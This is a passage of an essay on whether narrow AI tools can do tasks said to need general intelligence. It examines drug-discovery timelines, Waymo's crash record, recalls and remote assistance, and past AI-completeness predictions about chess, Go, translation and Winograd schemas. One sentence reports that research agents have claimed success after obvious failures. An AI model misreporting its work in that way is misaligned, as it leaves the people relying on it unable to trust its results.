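If thinking becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 9 + 3/*k* years. Thinking ten times as fast shortens it to 9.3 years, and infinitely fast thinking to 9, the same kind of limit as in the economic models. So faster thinking alone saves at most a quarter of the time, or just over a third if thinking took up half of the five years before trials. Narasimhan's hope of going from 12 years to about 8 therefore probably depends on shorter laboratory work or shorter trials as well.

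Better choices could save more time than faster thinking, just as they could save more money. Suppose researchers try one theory of a disease at a time, and a wrong theory fails at the end of phase 2, after eight years. If one theory in three is right, they go through two failures on average and get a drug after 28 years. If two in three are right, it takes 16 years. Choosing better saves 12 years, four times as much as infinitely fast thinking would. In practice, researchers test several theories at once, which reduces the difference, but a long pursuit of a wrong theory can easily waste more time than a slow trial.

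Institutions can save years too. Hill and Stein describe saquinavir, the first drug to block an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself. The FDA approved it in 1995, six years after structural biologists published the enzyme's structure. Development was this fast, without specialised or general AI, because regulators facing an epidemic had created faster routes to approval and because doctors could measure the virus in a patient's blood instead of waiting to see who died.

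### The comparison nobody has made

All these studies compare using narrow tools with not using them. Hill and Stein compare proteins that gained a structure with proteins that already had one, Hao and colleagues compare scientists who use AI with those who don't, and the trial figures compare AI companies with the rest of the industry. The studies give good evidence that people can use a narrow tool's output and that the tool changes what they work on. They can't show how much sooner a general system would have produced the same results, because no laboratory in the data had one.

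A funder could compare the two approaches by giving the same list of diseases to experts with specialised tools and to the most general AI system available, then following both sets of drugs through trials. Both kinds of AI would be long out of date by the time the results came in. They are also getting harder to tell apart, now that tools such as PandaOmics contain language models and chemists ask chatbots which tool to use. The comparison would be easiest at the start of drug development, where a laboratory can test each side's choices in human cells, as in the small comparison of liver drugs chosen by Peltz and by Co-Scientist. Each side made only two or three choices in that test, and a few hundred each would begin to give useful evidence.

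## Self-driving cars and rare situations

Driving has become the standard example for the argument from the long tail because a car on a public road has to deal with whatever it meets, whereas a laboratory can choose which jobs to give a specialised tool. According to this argument, a program can learn ordinary traffic from examples, but there is no end to the rare situations, such as a mattress in the fast lane, a police officer waving cars the wrong way round a roundabout, or a loose horse. Each might come up once in many millions of miles, but something of the sort comes up every day. Nobody can prepare a program for all of them, so a driverless car would need something close to a person's general understanding of the world.

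Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, wrote on Twitter in July 2021 that self-driving in general requires solving a large part of real-world AI. The Swedish trade article *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, published by etn.se, reports that an employee of a company selling remote help for driverless cars expects the cars always to meet situations that need human judgement. The company would benefit commercially if this were true.

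### How many surprises are left

In 1953 I. J. Good, who later described the ultraintelligent machine, published a way to estimate how many surprises remain, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort the events seen so far into kinds, and count the kinds that have come up exactly once. The chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before is about

(kinds seen once) / (events seen)

Suppose a fleet of cars has recorded a million events, and 500 of them were each the only one of their kind. For any of those 500, nothing in the rest of the record would have prepared the cars for it. So the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 500 in a million, or 0.05 per cent, and about 500 of the next million events should be unlike any already recorded.

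Surprises get rarer with experience, but a growing fleet can still have more of them. If the rate of surprises halves whenever experience quadruples, the rate after 100 million events is a tenth of the rate after one million. But if the fleet has also grown from one million events a year to 100 million, it has ten times as many surprises a year, for example 5,000 instead of 500.

The estimate depends on how finely someone divides events into kinds, and it doesn't measure how much harm a surprise causes. A car should respond to many unfamiliar objects in the same way, by slowing down and going around them.

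If cars drive *n* miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that their death rate is below about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate the chance of at least one death would have been over 95 per cent. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation, known as the rule of three, to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. Measuring a rate like that to within 20 per cent takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, and so about 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

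*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The figure of 275 million miles comes from a different formula, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has almost covered the shorter distance. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that they add about 50 million a quarter. In September, Waymo was running a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026).

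At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving over the same distance would involve about three deaths. A record of no deaths would therefore barely be enough evidence of an improvement, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about them.

Injury crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo reports 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash.

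| Crashes in which someone was hurt | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 |

The figures for human drivers come from police records for the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises them to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo's researchers have published two such comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The first found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes but only 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds, according to *Where ADS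 Crashes Differ* (2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has checked the result independently. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives rates 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because it compares cars that drove mostly in the dense centre with people driving all over the region, including Oakland.

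Waymo also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, with 88 per cent fewer for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

All these comparisons leave out snow and almost all freeway driving. About half the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. And the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

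A low crash rate also doesn't show that the cars cope with rare situations, since human drivers have most of their crashes in ordinary ones. Suppose that rare situations cause 5 per cent of human injury crashes, and that the software is three times as likely as a person to crash in them but 97 per cent less likely to crash the rest of the time. Given the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, the software's overall rate would be 3.77 × (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.03), or about 0.67, which matches the rate Waymo reports. I have no evidence for these proportions, but nobody outside the company could rule them out from the average alone.

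Other operators can't yet be compared this way, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Tesla publishes crash statistics for its "Full Self-Driving" software, but two US senators have asked the safety regulator to examine them (Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026)). Baidu and Pony.ai run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities, but a fair comparison would need the same crash reports and mileage from them.

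### Where the cars have failed

Waymo's recalls are better evidence of how its cars handle unusual situations than its averages are. These recalls are normally software updates, so the cars can stay in service.

| Recall | What the software handled badly | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The movement of a towed vehicle | 444 |
| Later in 2024 | A wooden utility pole | over 670 |
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar obstacles | 1,212 |
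| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 2,895 |
| Spring 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Closed work zones on freeways | 3,871 |

Several of these look like failures in rare situations. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026)). Waymo cars also drove into closed freeway work zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). But the earlier obstacles included common ones such as gates, and KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* says that regulators described some of them as obstacles that "a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

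School buses are an even more ordinary case. They stop every school day with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, and every learner driver in America has to know the rule about stopping for them. Austin's school district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, including one where a student was still in the road (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026)). Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026 (Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

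The school-bus cases are worrying, but they don't fit the long-tail argument well. According to that argument, software can learn common situations but will have trouble with rare ones. Here the situation was common, the rule was simple, and the company knew about the problem.

Crash statistics leave out some failures. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). In July, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the cars' makers (Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

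### Staying in bounds, stopping and asking

Waymo limits where and when its cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The company adds territory gradually, including nearly 250 square miles across five areas in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It also restricts service after problems. It tightened its weather limits the same day as the flood, and after the work-zone incidents it took its cars off freeways until it had a fix.

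Within those bounds, a car that can't decide what to do can usually stop. This helps a lot because stopping takes much less understanding than working out what is going on, though it still takes some. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was supposed to be the safe option, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

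A car that stops or hesitates can also get help from a person. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes a system in which the car sends a question to a remote agent, who suggests what to do but doesn't steer. The car can reject the suggestion. Answers take seconds, and the car has usually resolved the question by itself before one arrives. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

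None of the seven companies that Senator Ed Markey questioned would say how often remote workers help their cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks they keep quiet because the answer would show how limited the systems are. Waymo's staffing sets an upper limit on how much help its cars can get. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo (2026)). Even if the agents were never idle, each ride would get less than two minutes of human attention on average. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

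A few seconds of bad advice can still do harm. One of the Austin school-bus incidents involved a remote agent, according to techyes.pages.dev (2026).

Remote help also relies on cars needing it at different times. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the remote agents fell behind, and stopped cars blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service. In a hypothetical case, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per question can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask a question every two minutes, 500 questions arrive each minute and the queue grows by 360 a minute.

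Simulators let developers find some rare situations before cars encounter them on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one that generates its own traffic instead of replaying scripted scenes. In about 6,000 simulated test runs, an open-source driving system called Autoware Universe crashed about 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Waymo has also reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo says its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. But a simulator produces only what its model of the world contains, so it won't test a car on a flooded road unless someone has modelled one.

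Broad AI models may fill some of that gap. In December 2025 Waymo said that its driving software includes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Two months later it described a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator can produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado.

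### Does this count against the requirement claim?

Whatever models it contains, Waymo's software is a narrow tool by the definition used here, because it does one bounded kind of task. It drives paying passengers through city traffic, and its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. So endless rare situations don't by themselves make a task impossible for narrow AI, provided the system may refuse some jobs, stop, and ask for help.

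The Gemini component makes the conclusion less clear. If the car relies on a model trained on much of human knowledge to recognise the burning vehicle, then it has some of the general understanding that it would need according to the long-tail argument. Measuring how much the component contributes would require comparing the same cars with and without it.

The record is also weaker evidence against the claim about speed. Google began the project in 2009, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the 3 trillion that Americans drive. A more general system might have reached this point sooner, but much of the time may have gone on mapping, permits, building cars and justified caution, which a more intelligent system would not have avoided.

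### Which research tasks allow a safe stop

The same arrangement could work in research if the software detects its own uncertainty, waiting does little harm, and somebody can answer the question. The table gives rough judgements on the last two conditions.

| Task | Harm from waiting | Who can answer, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule | Almost none | A chemist, in minutes or days |
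| Predict a protein's structure | Almost none | A structural biologist, perhaps after months of experiments |
| Run a laboratory robot | Cells die or a reaction overheats | A technician, in minutes |
| Set doses in a clinical trial | Patients may go without a treatment that works | A doctor or the trial's safety board, in hours or weeks |
| Explain an unexpected result | Delay | Possibly nobody yet |

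Stopping to wait for a person's help is mostly easier in research than on the road, because a program that designs molecules can wait overnight and a car in a traffic lane can't. But getting an answer is much harder in research. A Waymo agent needs a driving licence and a few seconds, while an expert may need months to find out why a control molecule helped sick mice. One Waymo agent covers about 43 cars. One expert can cover 13 drug projects if each needs two weeks of full attention twice a year, but only two if each needs two weeks every month.

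Mistakes may also be harder to notice in research than in driving. A crash is difficult to miss, but a wrong result can look just like a right one, and research agents have reported success after obvious failures.

Unfamiliar situations are also more valuable in research than in driving. A taxi company loses little when its cars avoid flooded roads. A laboratory that kept its tools away from everything unfamiliar would make fewer mistakes, but it would also miss observations like the one that led to penicillin. If a research tool stops and asks for help whenever it encounters something unfamiliar, a person still has to do the hardest part of the work.

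## Past predictions that a task would need general intelligence

People have expected many tasks, including driving, to require a generally intelligent machine. Computer scientists call such tasks AI-complete. Machines have since done several of them. If narrow tools were enough for those tasks, that is a reason to be wary of similar claims about finding cures or new energy sources.

### What AI-complete means

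*AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) traces the term "AI-complete" to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defined an AI-complete problem as one whose solution would require human-level AI. Its examples were human-level vision and language understanding.

The name imitates NP-completeness, a mathematical idea about problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be very slow to find. For example, checking that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once takes little time, but finding such a timetable can take far longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest of this kind. A computer can quickly rewrite any problem of this kind as any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

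Task A reduces to task B if a machine could do A by using a perfect solver for B. *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks* (2022) adapts this definition to robots. For example, working out what some pronouns refer to reduces to translation. In his 1970 thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd discussed a sentence about city councilmen who refused to give some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* explains that a translator into French has to know who feared violence, because "they" is *ils* for the councilmen and *elles* for the women. A program with access to a perfect translator could find out who feared violence by checking the French pronoun, so translation is at least as hard as working out pronouns like this one.

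To prove that translation is AI-complete, someone would have to show that a fairly simple program could rewrite every intellectual task as a translation problem. A more powerful program could ignore the translation system and do the task itself, so every problem would count as AI-complete. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the same point about ordinary computing problems.

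Yampolskiy's formal definition starts from an imaginary oracle that can do whatever any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a fast algorithm can convert any other problem the oracle can solve into that problem. He proves that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete. The proof is short because it relies only on the examiner being able to ask about any problem that people can solve, which means the test already contains every other task.

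Practical tasks such as driving are different, because nobody knows how to use a system that only drives to answer a question about immunology. Someone could write the question on a road sign with an arrow for each answer, but a car doesn't have to obey such signs to be useful. Whether a task is complete depends on every possible input, but a useful tool only has to handle the inputs that arise in practice. Even NP-completeness is a poor guide to what computers can usefully do. School timetabling is NP-complete in general, yet schools produce timetables by computer every year.

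John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the notion of AI-completeness worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, suggested that one such problem might be deciding whether a sentence of formal logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its terms. No program can do this for every sentence. Shipman (2007) replied that the problem is at least as hard as the AI-complete ones, but is itself AI-complete only if people can do something that no computer can.

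Nobody has yet proved that any practical task is AI-complete, mainly because there is no exact description of everything human minds can do. Yampolskiy assumes such a description for his oracle. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) instead includes a person in its model of computation and classifies problems by how much of the work the person and the machine each do. This suits the disputed cases better, because people and narrow tools share the work in those cases. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Complete*, people mostly use the term "AI-complete" just to convey that a problem is very hard.

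### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought the programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", and might say they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

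IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction, which Davis had found far-fetched even in 1979.

Go was the next candidate, because it has far more possible moves than chess and who is ahead is much harder to judge. Two months after Kasparov's defeat, George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that this might take a hundred years. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016. A later program, AlphaZero, used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but its developers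 trained a separate network for each.

### Translation and conversation

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a toy box that a child had been looking for and found. Readers realise that the pen is a playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out. He thought a machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he considered too fanciful to discuss.

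In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural networks that were trained on sentences paired with their translations and could only translate. Two years later, Microsoft said its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Other researchers found that evaluators who saw whole documents instead of single sentences still preferred the human translations. Broad language models, trained on encyclopedias and much else that people have written, now translate too. Bar-Hillel was wrong about what programs could do, but something close to his universal encyclopedia turned out to be useful.

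Yampolskiy quotes a 1992 encyclopedia of AI on conversation: "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system". Some people had already mistaken the 1966 program ELIZA for a person. It imitated a psychotherapist by encouraging the user to keep talking. In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old boy, fooled 30 per cent of judges, according to Commonsense Reasoning.

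Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a harder test in 2025. Judges chatted by text with a person and a program for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a certain character, judges picked it as the person 73 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 was a broad model that could also write software and summarise reports, so the prediction fits the result better here than in chess. But passing as a person in five minutes of small talk is far short of the "complete" system in the encyclopedia.

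### The Winograd case

Hector Levesque wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by giving evasive answers, so in 2011 he proposed one made of sentences like Winograd's. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that always chose the first noun, or always the nearest, would get exactly one sentence in each pair right.

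In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern claimed that anything that answered a series of the test's questions correctly would, with very high probability, be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred to defend the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. They expected a successful program to need common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else.

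*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best program at the only contest, in 2016, got 58 per cent on a set of similar pronoun problems, and that by November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1 per cent on the original sentences. Guessing would give about half on the contest problems. The language model's developers had trained it on a large amount of ordinary text and then on about 40,000 questions of the same kind. The model couldn't hold a conversation, though other researchers could retrain the underlying model for other language tasks.

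Some of the sentences were easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a program can tell what "it" refers to from word associations. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences had this flaw.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for less obvious clues. Their model got 89.7 per cent of the sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 79.4 per cent of pairs. Errors scattered at random would produce nearly the same drop (0.897² is about 0.80), so it is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. When they deleted the two nouns, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the model still chose the right noun 60.7 per cent of the time. A person might also do better than guessing on that fragment, but the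 result suggests that the wording contained clues to some answers.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased a larger set of similar questions, and every model tested did worse on the reworded versions. The accuracy of the largest Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 70 per cent. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are evidence about what the original success meant but don't show what AI can do now.

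Davis and Morgenstern have since accepted, in a paper with Kocijan and colleagues, that solving these sentences doesn't show common sense, let alone intelligence. Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a February 2011 email, predicting that clever engineers would find tricks for the test without solving the problem of understanding. He was right about pronouns, though he had been wrong about chess, which Davis had judged correctly. Even people who have thought hard about intelligence seem to find it difficult to tell which tasks need it.

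### Scoring the predictions

The table scores the claim that each task would need general intelligence.

| Task | Claim | Success | What else the system could do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1979 | 1997 | Nothing | Wrong |
| Beat a Go champion | 1997 | 2016 | Nothing | Wrong |
| Translate ordinary text well | 1960 | Late 2010s | Nothing at first; later systems could do much more | Mostly wrong |
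| Answer the Winograd questions | 2012 | 2019 | Little without retraining | Wrong |
| Pass for a person for five minutes | 1992 | 2025 | A wide range of written work | Undecided |

Games are the clearest counterexample to the argument that a machine needs general intelligence for a task because people use it. People play chess with the general abilities they use for everything else, but machines can play it without them. The same may be true of many steps in research.

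The language tasks are harder to interpret. A defender of the requirement claim can argue that the best systems had to learn from a huge variety of text, so the tasks did need something general. But the 2019 model had learned from text on many subjects and still couldn't do most intellectual tasks, so broad training doesn't guarantee broad ability. These cases support a weaker claim, that training on a wide range of material may be the quickest or cheapest way to get a tool for one job.

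Another possible reply is that the machines passed tests that were easier than the real tasks. This is convincing for the Winograd questions, which were meant as a test of common sense. But anyone who says afterwards that a test was too easy concedes that passing it didn't require general intelligence, and should say in advance what would count as doing the real task.

Weak tests are less of a problem for cures. A drug that keeps patients alive is a success even if a program found it by a shortcut nobody understands. The problem returns when researchers rely on a substitute for patient outcomes, such as a blood test or a result in mice, because a program can find drugs that improve the substitute without helping patients.

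### Changing the definition

AI researchers have long complained that critics redefine intelligence after every success. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. A formal definition of hard problems from 2003 shifts in a similar way. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were designing tests to keep automated programs off websites, called a problem hard if no current program could solve it and AI researchers agreed that it was hard. Under this definition, a problem stops being hard once a program solves it. That makes sense for website security, but it doesn't help predict what a task will need.

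Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He meant that the program reveals nothing about how people play. He may seem to have changed his standard too, but his concern is reasonable and separate from the question of whether a machine needs general intelligence to win.

It is reasonable to drop a test of general intelligence that turns out to be bad. The chess computer Deep Blue was never general AI, and saying so doesn't change the definition. But it would be a mistake to drop chess and then trust the same intuition just as much about the next task. One good safeguard is to ask a test's designers what the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked those of the Winograd test in 2012, which was whether a system's success would by itself convince them that it was intelligent.

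Past successes also don't show that the next task can be solved in the same way. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed predictions about AI. It took 39 years, and the methods of the winning program, Deep Blue, were then of little use for Go, which needed a different approach. The successful systems also had plenty of easily obtained training data, in the form of simulated games or existing text. An AI system searching for an Alzheimer's treatment would have neither a simulator that reliably predicts what will help patients nor millions of past successes to learn from.

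### Which predictions people remember

Famous failed predictions are a biased sample, partly because one narrow system that does a task can disprove the claim that the task needs general AI, but no number of failed narrow systems can prove it. Suppose people make this claim about 100 tasks and are right about 50 of them. If narrow systems have so far done 20 of the other 50, those 20 are the only settled cases, and the claim was wrong in all of them.

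A list written before the results were known is a fairer sample. In 2012 Yampolskiy listed 15 problems that he considered probably AI-complete, most of them because other researchers had said so. They include translation, understanding speech and working out which sense of a word a writer intends, all of which machines now do well enough to be useful. But the list also includes foreign policy, dreaming and "problem solving", for which success is hard to define.

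People can score only tasks with a clear goal, and a clear goal also makes it possible to build a narrow tool. In all five cases in the table, people chose the task and defined success before the machine started. These cases are good evidence that machines can do surprisingly difficult things once people have done that, but they provide very little evidence about whether a machine needs general intelligence to choose the problem itself. Hassabis wants to test that ability by asking whether an AI could arrive at general relativity.
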